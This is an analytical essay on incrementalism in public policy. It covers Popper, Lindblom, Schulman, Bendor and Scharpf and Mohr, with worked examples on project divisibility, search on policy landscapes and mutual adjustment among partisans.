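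Popper's method also requires officials to want to know whether their policies work. Critical Rationalism's *Popper on social engineering* (2012) calls Popper naive about the ability of governments, even democratic ones, to evaluate what they do and learn from it. Popper said his method "might" lead politicians to look for their own mistakes, but he gave little reason to expect that they would.

### Is reducing suffering enough?

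Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using it would end all human suffering, so anyone who treats negative utilitarianism as the whole of ethics should apparently approve. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* also points out that abolishing suffering throughout the living world would require a more utopian project than any Popper attacked.

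Ninian's brother, J. J. C. Smart, replied in *Negative utilitarianism* that we should read Popper more charitably than this. Popper's words support Smart. Popper proposed fighting avoidable misery as an aim of public policy, and he also wanted everyone to have the right to arrange their own life, as far as this is compatible with the equal rights of others. The ruler with the weapon would violate that right completely.

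This avoids the worst implication of Popper's view, but it leaves him without a precise rule. If liberty matters as well as suffering, a reformer needs a way to weigh them when, for example, compulsory quarantine reduces disease but restricts people's freedom. Popper also said that all generations have an equal right to consideration, but that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. This is a good reason not to starve people today for a promised paradise, but it helps much less with a danger that will hurt nobody for a century and that only people alive now can prevent.

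## For which decisions are small steps the right method?

Trial and error can't suit every decision, because a danger that will hurt nobody for a century gives a reformer no early results to learn from. Braybrooke and Lindblom did not claim that it suits them all. In *A Strategy of Decision*, they sorted decisions by how well the decision-makers understand the matter and how large a change they are making. Both are matters of degree, but dividing each in two gives a grid with four cells.

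| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Some administrative and technical decisions. Method: synoptic analysis | Revolutionary and utopian decisions. Method: none |
| Poorly understood | Ordinary incremental politics. Method: disjointed incrementalism, among others | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities. Method: none that anyone has formalised |

A bridge authority can use synoptic analysis to decide how many toll booths to staff on a Monday morning. It has perhaps a dozen options and knows roughly how many cars will come, and everyone agrees that short queues and low wage costs are good. An analyst can work out the queue for each option and pick the best. Lindblom objected only when people extended this kind of calculation to subjects such as inflation.

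In Lindblom's view, most political decisions are small changes that nobody fully understands. A legislature that raises unemployment benefit by 5 per cent can't predict exactly how many people will take longer to find work. But it can look at what happened after earlier rises and change the rate again next year.

Braybrooke and Lindblom left the cell for large, well-understood changes without a method because they doubted that anyone understands a large change well enough to use one. In their view, revolutionaries and utopians only act as if they do. This view seems too strict. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an encyclopedia article, argues that large changes are more likely to work and to last when long experience has produced both agreement on values and adequate knowledge. Airline deregulation in the United States may be an example. The federal government had controlled fares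 and routes for forty years when Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls. By then, economists could compare federally controlled fares with the lower fares on flights within California and Texas, which were exempt from the federal rules.

Large, poorly understood changes are the hardest cases. German reunification in 1990 was a grand opportunity, since the West German government had months to act and no close precedent. The COVID-19 lockdowns were a response to a crisis, and *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction* treats them as major policy made with uncertain information and severe time pressure. An incrementalist might have preferred to try a mild measure and watch the results for two weeks. Waiting would also have been a decision with very large consequences, because infections grow about 25-fold in two weeks if they double every three days.

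Braybrooke and Lindblom offered no formal method for such cases. Policymaking usually returns to small steps later, because officials still have to carry out the decision and, according to the encyclopedia article, public support for strong action tends to fade.

The grid combines ignorance of the facts with disagreement about goals, which are better kept separate. The toll-booth calculation works only because nobody disputes the goals. People would still fight over a small change to abortion law even if its effects were quite predictable. The grid also has no axis for how much harm an error would do, which later writers on risky technologies made central to their own grids.

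### What makes a change small?

A change can be small in one respect and large in another. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) lists nine dimensions of bigness for investment projects, including physical size, cost, complexity, construction time and the number of people affected. The same applies to laws. Lowering the voting age from 18 to 16 may change a single number in a statute and cost very little, but it gives the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds.

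Dempster and Wildavsky (1979), in *On Change*, argued that no fixed size marks an increment. For government budgets, they proposed testing instead whether an agency's appropriation changes in a regular way from year to year. A budget that grows by 15 per cent every year doubles in about five years, yet the process is incremental on this definition because the same routine seems to produce each year's figure. Another agency's budget might grow by 2 per cent a year for a decade and then shrink by 6 per cent. That cut is smaller than the first agency's annual rise, but it breaks the pattern and suggests that something in the budget process has changed.

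This is a sensible way to study budgets, which governments make every year. It can't classify a decision that a government makes only once, such as whether to lower the voting age. Dempster and Wildavsky accepted that other meanings of "incremental" suit other purposes.

The lower end of the scale is also unclear. Incrementalism implies at least some change, and *Lindblom's lament* points out that Lindblom spent very little time on the option of doing nothing. Leaving a policy alone while conditions change can have large effects. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and a government never adjusts a cash benefit, the benefit loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

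Small steps are safe when experience with the current policy still applies after the change and the government can easily reverse it. A quarter-point rise in an interest rate usually meets both conditions. A permit to build ten houses on a flood plain looks just as small, but the residents will then want a road, a school and flood defences, and each of these makes it harder to move them. Social scientists call this path dependence.

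### Where the method loses its advantage

Many organisation theorists saw decentralisation and disjointed incrementalism as rational responses to a complex world. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, replied that this depends on the kind of complexity. He identified four conditions that make the method less useful relative to the alternatives, and argued that all four were implicit in the logic of muddling through. He used them to explain why some organisations in complex surroundings become fairly centralised and rely on planning.

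Lindblom's 1959 case for small steps assumed, among other things, that the results of one step are a guide to the next. This assumption fails where there is a threshold. A town that faces storm surges of four metres might build its sea wall one metre at a time. The sea would still come over the top after the first, second and third metres, so a council that judged each step by its results might stop at three metres, just before the wall became useful.

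Lindblom also assumed that results arrive in time to correct the policy. Diseases caused by asbestos typically appear decades after exposure. If a government had relaxed its exposure limit slightly every year, planning to stop when people fell ill, it could have taken twenty or thirty steps before the effects of the first one appeared. Reversing all the steps at once would not undo the harm that the later ones had already done.

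Small steps also require that a government can afford repeated trials. A ministry can redesign a tax form every year, but a poor country that can finance only one large port will not get a second try, so it has good reason to spend heavily on analysis before it starts.

Lustick's claim was about relative usefulness, so comprehensive planning may still work badly. A planner who had to set the asbestos limit before anyone fell ill would also have been guessing. The town with the sea wall is better placed because engineers can estimate the height of a surge before building. Thresholds therefore favour planning when somebody can find out roughly where they are. When nobody can, both methods do badly, and it may be wiser to keep well away from the danger.

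### Projects that need full scale

Paul Schulman argued in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) that political scientists had overlooked a class of policies that are indivisible. He observed that they usually pictured policy as something a government can hand out in pieces, in proportion to each group's power or publicised need. Highway money is like this, because half the money buys roughly half the roads. Schulman's main example of an indivisible policy was crewed space exploration, since half the money for a Moon landing does not buy half a landing.

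Indivisibility also makes bargaining harder. If supporters of a highway programme want to spend $20 billion and opponents want to spend nothing, they can settle on $10 billion and each get part of what they want. The Apollo programme cost $25.4 billion between 1961 and 1972. A compromise at half that sum might have been worse for both sides than either a landing or no programme, because the money would have been spent without getting anyone to the Moon.

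Apollo's goal was indivisible, but an incrementalist can reply that its engineers divided much of the work into steps. NASA put single astronauts into space in the Mercury programme, practised docking and spacewalks in Gemini, and sent Apollo 8 and Apollo 10 around the Moon before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

This is true, but it narrows Schulman's claim rather than refuting it, because the government still had to commit to the whole project early. Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, examined the 1961 decision to aim for a landing before 1970, which the government made when the United States had hardly any experience of human spaceflight. Such commitments are rare. According to NASA's own history, nothing similar has followed Apollo, because the conditions that made it possible have not recurred.

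Another reply is that a series of repeatable steps can often reach an ambitious goal more cheaply. In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) compared 181 NASA missions, which they classed as mostly one-off designs, with 22 missions by SpaceX, a private company that kept improving the same family of rockets. Among the missions with cost data, NASA's 118 ran over budget by 90 per cent on average and SpaceX's 16 by about 1 per cent. NASA took about 82 months from the decision to build to the first successful launch, and SpaceX about 49.

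The comparison is somewhat biased in SpaceX's favour. Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's overruns from the budget at the time it decided to invest, but SpaceX's from its winning bid, when there is usually less uncertainty. They tested whether this could explain the gap in overruns and concluded that the gap was much too large. A more serious problem is that SpaceX started more than forty years after NASA, and drew on NASA's contracts and decades of public research. Its record is good evidence for repeatable designs once somebody has shown that the task is possible, but weaker evidence about what would have worked in 1961. SpaceX could also sell one launch to orbit at a time, which makes its product far more divisible than a Moon landing.

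If a project really is indivisible, that may be a reason to avoid it. Large dams are a clear case, because a dam that is 90 per cent complete is worth no more than no dam. Ansar and colleagues studied 245 of them and found that three in four cost more than planned. Planners typically expected $1.40 of benefits per dollar of cost, and in 47 per cent of the dams the overrun alone was enough to cancel that margin. Argentina and Paraguay agreed on the Yacyretá dam in 1973 and completed it in 2011. World Bank evaluators found that the bank had several times had good reason to stop before the main works were too far advanced, but it carried on.

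Only 14 per cent of the road projects in a companion sample had overruns that large. This fits the idea that divisible projects are safer, since a government can open a road in sections. But railways can also open in sections, and just over half of the rail projects had overruns that large, so divisibility can't be the whole explanation.

David Collingridge, a British writer on the control of technology, traced a number of costly technical failures to a lack of flexibility and of learning by trial and error, as *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* recounts.

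Schulman is right that some goals are worthless when half achieved, but planners often treat a project as indivisible without looking hard for a divisible alternative, as his critics argue. Ansar and colleagues found that the World Bank's business cases for dams usually covered only one or two alternatives and left out options such as many small generators. Apollo's prestige has encouraged the same habit. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that politicians regularly propose sudden, large increases in research spending modelled on Apollo, including campaigns against cancer under Presidents Nixon and Obama. Yet cancer is many diseases, and a treatment for one of them is valuable even if the others remain incurable.

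### Moving a decision to another cell

A government may be able to make a large, poorly understood change easier to handle. The most familiar way is to run a pilot, which makes the change smaller and lets officials learn from it before they go further.

But a pilot can mislead when effects depend on scale. For example, a government might train 100 jobseekers in a region with 1,000 jobseekers and 500 vacancies. If 80 of them find work, compared with the 50 expected without training, the pilot seems to have created 30 jobs, but other jobseekers would have filled those jobs. If the government then trains all 1,000 and the number of vacancies stays the same, 500 people will find work, as before. A better pilot would train everyone in some regions and nobody in others, though this costs more and yields fewer cases to compare.

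Another way is to divide the project into parts. In 2002 the British government launched a national programme to computerise the health service in England, including patient records, appointments, prescriptions and medical images. Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that the budget rose from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion before the government decided in 2011 to dismantle the programme, and that even by generous estimates its benefits were a quarter of the cost. Hospitals could have used an appointments system without a national image archive, so the government could have built and tested one system before deciding about the next.

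Dividing a project into parts works only if the parts fit together. An appointments system is of limited use if it identifies patients differently from the records system. Somebody therefore has to settle the common rules first, and those rules become harder to change as more parts rely on them. Working in small steps still requires a little comprehensive planning at the start, on the decision that is hardest to reverse.

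Officials can also improve their understanding without changing any policy, by researching a question that the decision depends on. In the 1960s some scientists feared that a spacecraft landing on the Moon would sink into deep dust, which would have made NASA's crewed lander useless. NASA sent an uncrewed probe, Surveyor 1, which landed safely in 1966 and showed that the ground could bear its weight.

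Research helps only when people have picked the right question. Apollo's engineers underestimated the danger of a fire during ground tests, and three astronauts died in one in January 1967. Research also can't settle what a goal is worth. The Surveyor probes could show that a Moon landing was possible, but Congress still had to decide whether to spend the money on that or on something else.

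## Do small steps find better policies in models and experiments?

Suppose a government can choose among ten policies, arranged in a row so that each differs only slightly from the next. It can see the value of only its current policy and the policies next to it.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

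A government that starts at policy 2 sees that policy 3 is better and moves there. Policies 2 and 4 are both worse than policy 3, so the government stops there, at a value of 6, and never finds policy 8, which is worth 9. Policy 3 is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than its neighbours but not the best policy overall. A standard objection to small steps is that they get stuck at such points.

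Jumping from policy 3 to a random policy helps on average only if the government can undo the jump. The ten values average 5.3, and only three of them beat policy 3's value of 6. If the government can't undo the jump, it loses 0.7 a year on average. If it can, it still loses 0.7 on average in the trial year, but then it keeps the new policy if it's better or goes back to policy 3 if it isn't, and averages 6.6 in every later year. Those gains make up for the trial-year loss within two more years.

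A jump followed by small steps does better still. A government that lands on any of policies 6 to 10 will climb to policy 8, and one that lands on policies 1 to 4 will climb back to policy 3. From policy 5 it could climb to either. Slightly more than half of these jumps end at policy 8, the best one, and none ends at a policy worth less than 6, though the government may have to go through some bad policies on the way.

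### Smooth and rugged problems

Real policies have many parts that affect one another. Researchers often study such problems with the NK model from evolutionary biology. In this model, a policy consists of N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. When K is zero, there is only one peak, as *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) explains.

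With 20 independent yes-or-no choices, a government can settle each one separately and reach the best of 1,048,576 combinations in at most 20 changes. When every choice depends on all the others, changing any one gives the combination a completely new value. A combination is then a local optimum if it is better than the 20 others that differ from it by one choice. About 50,000 combinations meet this condition.

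In *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity*, Chanda and Yayavaram (2020) wrote a program that muddles through such problems. They sorted 20 choices into four clusters, rather like government departments. The program changes one choice at a time and accepts the change if it improves that cluster, even if it harms the others. At the end, it returns to the best combination it found. Across 10,000 simulated problems, the program beat ordinary climbing when each choice depended on eight or more others, but did worse when each depended on three or fewer.

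Neglecting some consequences helps here because a department that ignores its effects on other departments will sometimes accept a change that makes the whole policy worse, and so get off a low peak. In the row of ten, the search might move down through policies 4 and 5 and then up to policy 8. Lindblom defended neglect differently, by relying on other people to notice what an analyst missed.

The result is less encouraging for governments than it looks, because the program can return to its best combination without harm, whereas a government would have lived under all the bad ones. The ordinary climbers also searched less, because they stopped at the first peak they reached. A fairer comparison would have let them use their remaining steps to start again elsewhere. In the row of ten, for instance, three climbs from random starting points would all miss policy 8 only about 9 per cent of the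 time. Chanda and Yayavaram also got better results when they let the program change two choices at once, which is evidence against keeping steps as small as possible.

### Bendor's model of muddling through

In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) turned Lindblom's theory into mathematics because verbal arguments about it had been inconclusive. According to Callander (2008), in *Searching for Good Policies*, policymakers in the model choose each period between the current policy and one alternative that comes from outside the model. Bendor used the model to examine three of Lindblom's claims: that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, to have several decision-makers work on it, and to search close to the current policy.

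The claims about repeated attempts and several decision-makers hold if different policy areas do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. For example, if each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of finding an improvement, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether one office makes all five or five offices make one each.

Under other realistic kinds of conflict, both claims fail. Suppose a transport department makes a change that raises travellers' welfare by 2 points and lowers residents' by 3. The housing department responds with a change that raises residents' welfare by 2 points and lowers travellers' by 3. Each department has improved things by its own measure, but travellers and residents are both a point worse off. If the departments keep making changes like these, both groups will lose more.

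Bendor found even less support for small steps, Lindblom's best-known recommendation. In many plausible settings, searching close to the current policy does not have the advantages Lindblom claimed.

Lindblom argued that officials can predict the effects of a small change more accurately than those of a large one. But a small change also makes less difference, so officials need more accuracy to tell whether it is an improvement. Small changes are therefore easier to judge only if the errors in officials' estimates shrink faster than the effects do. Suppose a small change is worth 1 point and the estimates have a standard error of 1, while a large change is worth 4 points and the standard error is 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, officials will recognise the improvement 84 per cent of the time in both cases.

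Yayavaram and Chanda (2023), in *Decision making under high complexity*, object that Bendor, for mathematical convenience, added assumptions that have no counterpart in Lindblom's work. The objection is a reason to be careful about the details of Bendor's model. But Bendor was testing whether Lindblom's claims hold generally, and one plausible set of assumptions under which they fail is enough to show that they don't.

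*Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, 2026) compared nine ways of making group decisions by simulating 100 citizens who voted repeatedly on 25 laws, two at a time. The citizens' circumstances differed, so a law could help one and hurt another. Adding up how much each citizen stood to gain worked best when the laws interacted little. Over a wide middle range of complexity, having citizens rank the options and awarding points by rank worked better. Letting one randomly chosen citizen decide was the worst method, except when the laws affected everyone alike. The simulation supports drawing on many people's judgements, but it does not test small steps against large ones, because all nine methods changed at most two laws at a time.

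Several governments can also search for better policies at once. According to Callander and Harstad (2012), governments that want different things are less likely to wait for others to experiment, but their experiments are also less useful to one another. For example, California may learn little that is useful to it from school vouchers in Alabama.

### Large steps first, small steps later

Callander also built a model in which voters can compare every policy on a line, not just nearby ones. Each policy produces an outcome, and the decisive voter wants an outcome of zero. Voters know the outcome of the current policy and roughly how outcomes change as policy moves. In Callander's simulations, moving policy by one unit in the right direction lowers the expected outcome by 1 and adds 4 to its variance. The decisive voter's expected loss is the square of the expected outcome plus the variance.

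If the current outcome is 10, some of the possible first moves compare as follows:

| Size of move | Expected outcome | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The best first move is 8 units. It is also more likely to improve on the current policy than a move of one unit, with a chance of about 90 per cent compared with 69 per cent. If the current outcome were 3, the best move would be only one unit, and at 2 or below it would be best to keep the current policy. Once a policy has overshot zero, voters try policies between those they have already tried, and their steps become smaller.

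Voters can still get stuck. Suppose they start from an outcome of 3, move one unit in the hope of getting 2, and get 3.5 instead. Another attempt would have an expected loss of 10, while the original policy has a loss of 9. They go back, learn nothing new from a policy they have already tried, and so stay there for good. Depending on the starting point, voters got stuck in between 17 and 50 per cent of Callander's simulations.

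These voters weigh all the options but still give up too early, partly because they care only about the next term. They know in advance how outcomes tend to change and how risky a move is. A government facing an unfamiliar problem would have to guess both, so the model probably makes a bold first move look easier to choose than it is.

### Small steps in the laboratory

Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, studied incremental decisions with a two-player game. Each player runs one of the two firms in a market and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The game resembles an example in Lindblom's 1965 book, *The Intelligence of Democracy*. Players could learn about each other's decisions only from the history of their play. The experimenters varied the risk of making a bad decision and the uncertainty about where a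 course of action would lead.

Small steps can go wrong in such a game, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm makes 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If one firm raises its output to 4, it earns 20 and the other earns 15. The other firm can then raise its own profit by also making 4, but this leaves both earning 16. Each firm took a step that raised its own profit, and both ended up worse off, like the transport and housing departments. To get back to 18, one firm has to cut its output first and earn only 15 until the other follows.

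This kind of experiment can show how people adapt when such a move is more or less risky. It is a weaker test of whether muddling through beats planning, because all the players had limited information. Two people who each choose one number also face a far simpler problem than a legislature does.

### Dead as a strategy, useful in parts

Bendor concluded in 2015 that disjointed incrementalism is dead as a single strategy but that its parts thrive, often alongside optimisation. Route planning is an example. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. A program can start with any order, measure all 190 routes that differ from it by swapping two stops, switch to the shortest, and repeat until no swap shortens the route. This is local search, but it also optimises, because the program picks the best of the 190 at each step. It can then start again from another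 route, thousands of times if necessary, before the van sets out. Governments often have to put a policy into effect to find out how good it is, so the success of local search in computing is only partial evidence for muddling through.

Bendor advises treating the parts as a toolkit. *Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015), a Stanford business school interview, gives his hypothetical example of a hospital whose patients miss their appointments. A team that includes a doctor, a statistician and an administrator divides the problem among subcommittees, one of which finds out what other hospitals do. The team discovers that reminders work better 24 hours ahead than 72 hours ahead, which requires only a small change. It also learns that many patients have nobody to look after their children, so it borrows an idea from gyms and sets up drop-in childcare, which is a much bigger change for the hospital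 but already familiar elsewhere.

### Which problems suit small steps?

Herbert Simon compared a decision-maker's abilities and the structure of the task to the two blades of scissors. In *Bounded Rationality and Politics* (2010), Bendor complains that many social scientists look only at the abilities. Whether small steps work also depends on the task, particularly on four of its features.

Small steps suit smooth problems, whose parts interact little. But politicians can make a smooth problem more rugged. *The Politics of Kludges* (Kawai and Li, 2014) models opposed parties that patch existing policies without fixing their basic inefficiencies, and the policies become excessively complex. A party may even add a patch to make it harder for its opponents to change the policy later.

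Noisy results weaken the case for small steps, because small effects are harder to detect. Detecting an effect half as large generally takes four times as many observations, and a government that reviews a programme once a year may wait a long time for them.

Small steps usually compare better once the harm from errors is counted. Suppose policy 5 in the row of ten would bankrupt the government. A government that jumped at random ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of landing on it, while one that started elsewhere and only moved to better neighbouring policies would never do so. This protection requires knowing how good a neighbouring policy is before adopting it, and real governments often cannot know that.

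Either method can do better when the best policy changes over time. If the best policy shifts by one place a year, a government can follow it in small steps, while a long-term plan goes out of date. After a sudden change, experience with nearby policies may be of little use, although the change may also free a government from a local optimum. Actors' own decisions can also change which policy is best. *Decision Making on Fitness Landscapes* (2016) describes how one firm's decision can alter the landscape for other firms, whose reactions then alter it for the first.

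None of these models explains where new policy ideas come from, or who decides which policies count as close together. If officials in the row of ten had watched another country succeed with policy 8, they might have thought of it as a neighbour of policy 3 and adopted it at once.

The models also fix in advance what makes one result better than another. In Nunley's model, for example, citizens want different things, but each knows exactly how much every option is worth to them. Such models can't be used to test Lindblom's idea that people work out what they want by choosing between policies.

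## How can partisans coordinate policy without a coordinator?

An official who looks at a few options and ignores most of their consequences needs other people to catch what the official missed. In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Lindblom tried to explain how they can do so. He argued that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose or rules that fully settle how they must treat one another.

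Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a set of student notes on the book, illustrates this with pedestrians, who pass one another on the right although nobody tells them to. Their problem is easy because they all want to avoid a collision and care little which side they take. Government departments, legislators and interest groups often gain by thwarting one another, so Lindblom needed to show that adjustment works for them too.

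### What counts as coordination?

Lindblom defines a set of decisions as coordinated if the people making them have adjusted them so that the harm each decision does to the others is, to some degree, avoided, reduced, counterbalanced or outweighed. *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr, 1994), the most careful test of his theory, quotes this definition at the start.

Suppose a city's roads department plans to resurface a street in May, and its water department plans to dig up the same street in June, which would damage the new surface. The water department could avoid this harm by digging in April instead, reduce it by digging a narrower trench in June, or counterbalance it by paying for a new surface afterwards. If the old pipe is about to burst and the new one arrives only in June, the benefit of digging then may outweigh the harm.

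An observer can test for coordination by estimating how much damage the partisans' original plans would have done and comparing that with what happened. It doesn't matter whether anyone meant to coordinate. But the test is easy to pass, because even a small reduction in damage counts.

The word "outweighed" also means that some people can lose. Scharpf and Mohr read the definition as a version of the economist Nicholas Kaldor's rule, which approves a policy whenever its total gains exceed its total losses. On that reading, decisions can be perfectly coordinated and still leave some group worse off.

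### The forms of adjustment

Lindblom listed twelve methods and sorted them into two classes. In adaptive adjustment, a partisan changes its own decision without trying to change anyone else's. In manipulated adjustment, it tries to get a response. These are the main forms:

- *Adapting without seeking a response.* A school district learns that the city will close a bridge and sends its buses another way. It does not ask the city to reconsider, and it ignores the effect of its new routes on other people. Lindblom called this parametric adjustment.
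- *Deferring.* A highway agency plans a bypass around a nature reserve because it does not want to harm the parks department's work.
- *Negotiating.* Two agencies talk until they reach an agreement. They may persuade each other, or exchange threats and promises. Lindblom cited the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, which came out of an exchange of promises between the Army's engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation.
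- *Compensating.* An airport that wants a new runway pays to soundproof the houses under the flight path.
- *Trading favours.* A legislator votes for a colleague's harbour and later asks for the colleague's vote on a dam.
- *Acting first.* A port authority starts building a terminal, so the highway agency has to plan a road to it.
- *Working through third parties.* A group that cannot move the head of an agency persuades the president to dismiss that person.

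Scharpf and Mohr complain that Lindblom's full list of twelve methods of mutual adjustment is very mixed, and two of the methods are forms of hierarchical control. If giving orders counts as mutual adjustment, a central coordinator is just another partisan, and there is no difference between central coordination and mutual adjustment to examine. Lindblom's claim that partisans can coordinate without a coordinator is therefore only interesting if those two methods are excluded.

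How well a method works depends on what the partisans disagree about. For example, in a study that Scharpf and Mohr describe, the committees that set technical standards for international telecommunications often worked on overlapping subjects but did not try to coordinate overall. Whichever committee was further ahead chose its standard, and the others designed theirs to fit. Each might have preferred a different standard, but they all preferred compatible equipment to incompatible equipment, so adapting was enough to coordinate them.

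Competing trade unions face a different problem, because adapting to one another can leave them all worse off. If one union wins a large pay rise, prices go up a little for everybody, and the other unions demand larger rises to keep pace. Each union is responding sensibly, but the result can be an inflationary spiral.

### Watchdogs and rivals

Lindblom wrote in his 1959 article that watchdogs for neglected values can protect those values by getting damage repaired after another agency has caused it, or by anticipating the damage and preventing it. He thought it was enough for each interest to have influence somewhere, without taking part in every decision.

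Partisans also have a motive to look for mistakes in each other's forecasts. The officials who forecast the traffic for a new motorway want it to go ahead, so they may not check their forecast very hard, but a railway company competing for the same money will. Lindblom could therefore call partisanship an asset, because each partisan has to understand only one point of view, and conflict exposes what the others have overlooked.

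This led him to challenge the standard rule of putting closely connected problems in the same department. He thought it was sometimes better to separate them. A single ministry for roads and the environment might settle a dispute between two of its offices before anyone outside heard about it, whereas two ministries are more likely to argue in front of the cabinet.

When nobody prevents a mistake, someone has to deal with the harm later. American petrol is an example. In 1990 Congress required petrol sold in the smoggiest cities to contain added oxygen, which makes it burn more cleanly. The makers of ethanol, which in the United States comes mostly from maize, expected to supply the oxygen, but refiners mostly chose a chemical called MTBE.

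MTBE leaked from underground tanks into groundwater. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to shut wells that supplied about half its water. Water suppliers and residents protested, and in 1999 California's governor ordered refiners to phase the chemical out. Congress dropped the oxygen requirement in 2005, but the same law made refiners use growing amounts of renewable fuel, mainly ethanol. This increased demand for maize, and livestock farmers complained about the price of feed. After a drought in 2012, several state governors asked the federal government to suspend the renewable fuel requirement, but it refused.

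Much of this fits Lindblom's account. People who cared about smog, water and animal feed each defended their own interest, and none of them had to foresee the whole chain. Congress and California did correct the damage to groundwater, but slowly, and Santa Monica could not use its main wells again for more than a decade. The correction also depended on luck, since people can taste and smell MTBE at very low concentrations. A chemical with no taste might have stayed in the water much longer. Nobody had to weigh clean air, clean water and cheap feed against one another, so there is little reason to think the final balance among them was the best available.

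### How far is this like a market?

Lindblom took part of the idea from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had tried to generalise from the way markets coordinate. Polanyi described separate decision-makers who share a problem that none can solve from the centre. Each keeps adjusting to what the others have done until no one needs to make further changes. Lindblom thought this could happen even if the participants shared no problem and did not want to cooperate.

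In a market, if a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises and some plumbers switch to plastic pipes. They save copper for people who need it more, without having heard of the mine. This coordination is a by-product of decisions people make for their own reasons, and nobody has to collect all the facts. Lindblom thought politics could work the same way, and even suggested that a country's distribution of income might be best left as a by-product of narrower decisions.

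However, a plumber who buys copper has to pay for it, and so takes some account of what it is worth to other people. The water department that digs up a new road pays nothing for the damage unless someone makes it. A price also sums up a great deal of information in one number that everyone can use. A protest shows that somebody objects, but not how much they stand to lose, and protesters have a reason to exaggerate. People can also refuse to buy something if they dislike the price, but they have to pay a tax either way.

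Economists can also state the conditions under which a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Lindblom wanted to judge policies by the process that produced them, but he had no such result for politics.

Political adjustment may never settle down at all. The student notes observe that Lindblom's argument conflicts with later work in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Suppose three legislators rank three plans:

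| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Road | Railway | Canal |
| Legislator 2 | Railway | Canal | Road |
| Legislator 3 | Canal | Road | Railway |

Two of the three prefer the road to the railway, two prefer the railway to the canal, and two prefer the canal to the road. Whichever plan they adopt, a majority would rather have another one.

Lindblom was not much troubled by inconsistent policies. He argued that a society has no single set of preferences for its policies to be consistent with, and that conflicts among government programmes are part of how adjustment works. This defence is fair when changing course costs little, but a government that starts a road, abandons it for a railway and then begins a canal will have spent a lot of money without completing a usable route.

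### A test by simulation

Fritz Scharpf and Matthias Mohr used computer simulations to test how well the different forms of adjustment work. Each player chooses among a few policies, such as cutting the budget or raising taxes. Every player's choice affects every other player, and the program draws the payoffs at random between 0 and 100. Players move one at a time. They know their own options but cannot predict how others will respond, so each makes the move that would help it most if nobody else moved again.

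One of their examples has four players, A to D, with two options each. These are three of the sixteen possible outcomes:

| Outcome | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 69 | 46 | 18 | 153 |
| A switches | 97 | 29 | 52 | 0 | 178 |
| A and B both switch | 73 | 76 | 99 | 38 | 286 |

If the players simply adapt, A switches and gains 77. B has lost 40, so it switches too. No player can then do better by changing only its own choice, and the total happens to be the highest of the sixteen outcomes.

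If the players defer to one another, A cannot switch, because B and D would lose. Every other move from the starting point also hurts someone, so the total stays at 153. If the players can compensate one another, A gives B 40 and D 18 to cover their losses and still keeps 19 of its gain. B can then gain another 7 by switching, and the total reaches 286 again.

Scharpf and Mohr warn that this example is not typical. Simple adaptation usually failed with many players. It reached a stable outcome in 90 of 100 runs with two players, 55 with four, and only 6 with twelve. In the other runs, the players kept cycling, like the three legislators. Some stable outcomes were also worse than the starting point. Of 60 runs with three players and three options each, 28 reached a stable outcome, and in 5 of those the players' total had fallen.

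Deferring and compensating cannot lower the total, but they often fail to raise it. If a proposal is equally likely to help or hurt each of the other players, then in a group of ten it has a 1 in 512 chance of hurting none of the other nine. The next table shows the average gains, on a scale where the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1.

| Method and starting point | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
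|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring, from the worst outcome | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Deferring, from a random outcome | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Compensating, from the worst outcome | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Compensating, from a random outcome | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Both methods do much better from the worst starting point, because hardly anyone has much to lose. From an average starting point, most changes hurt somebody who is doing well.

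The players could always reach the best total if they all met, compared every combination and agreed on how to divide the gains, but this soon takes too much work as the number of players grows. Eight players with three options each have 6,561 combinations to compare, and 28 pairs of players who might quarrel over their shares. With twelve players, there are 531,441 combinations and 66 pairs.

The most successful method was a combination in which two or three of the eight players formed a coalition and chose the plan that was best for them jointly. They then had to get the others' consent, and could compensate any who would lose. Coalitions this small reached between two thirds and three quarters of the best possible total, even though three players have only 27 joint plans to compare. A random starting point is about halfway up the scale on average, so only part of that score is improvement,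 but the improvement is much larger than the gain from deferring or compensating alone.

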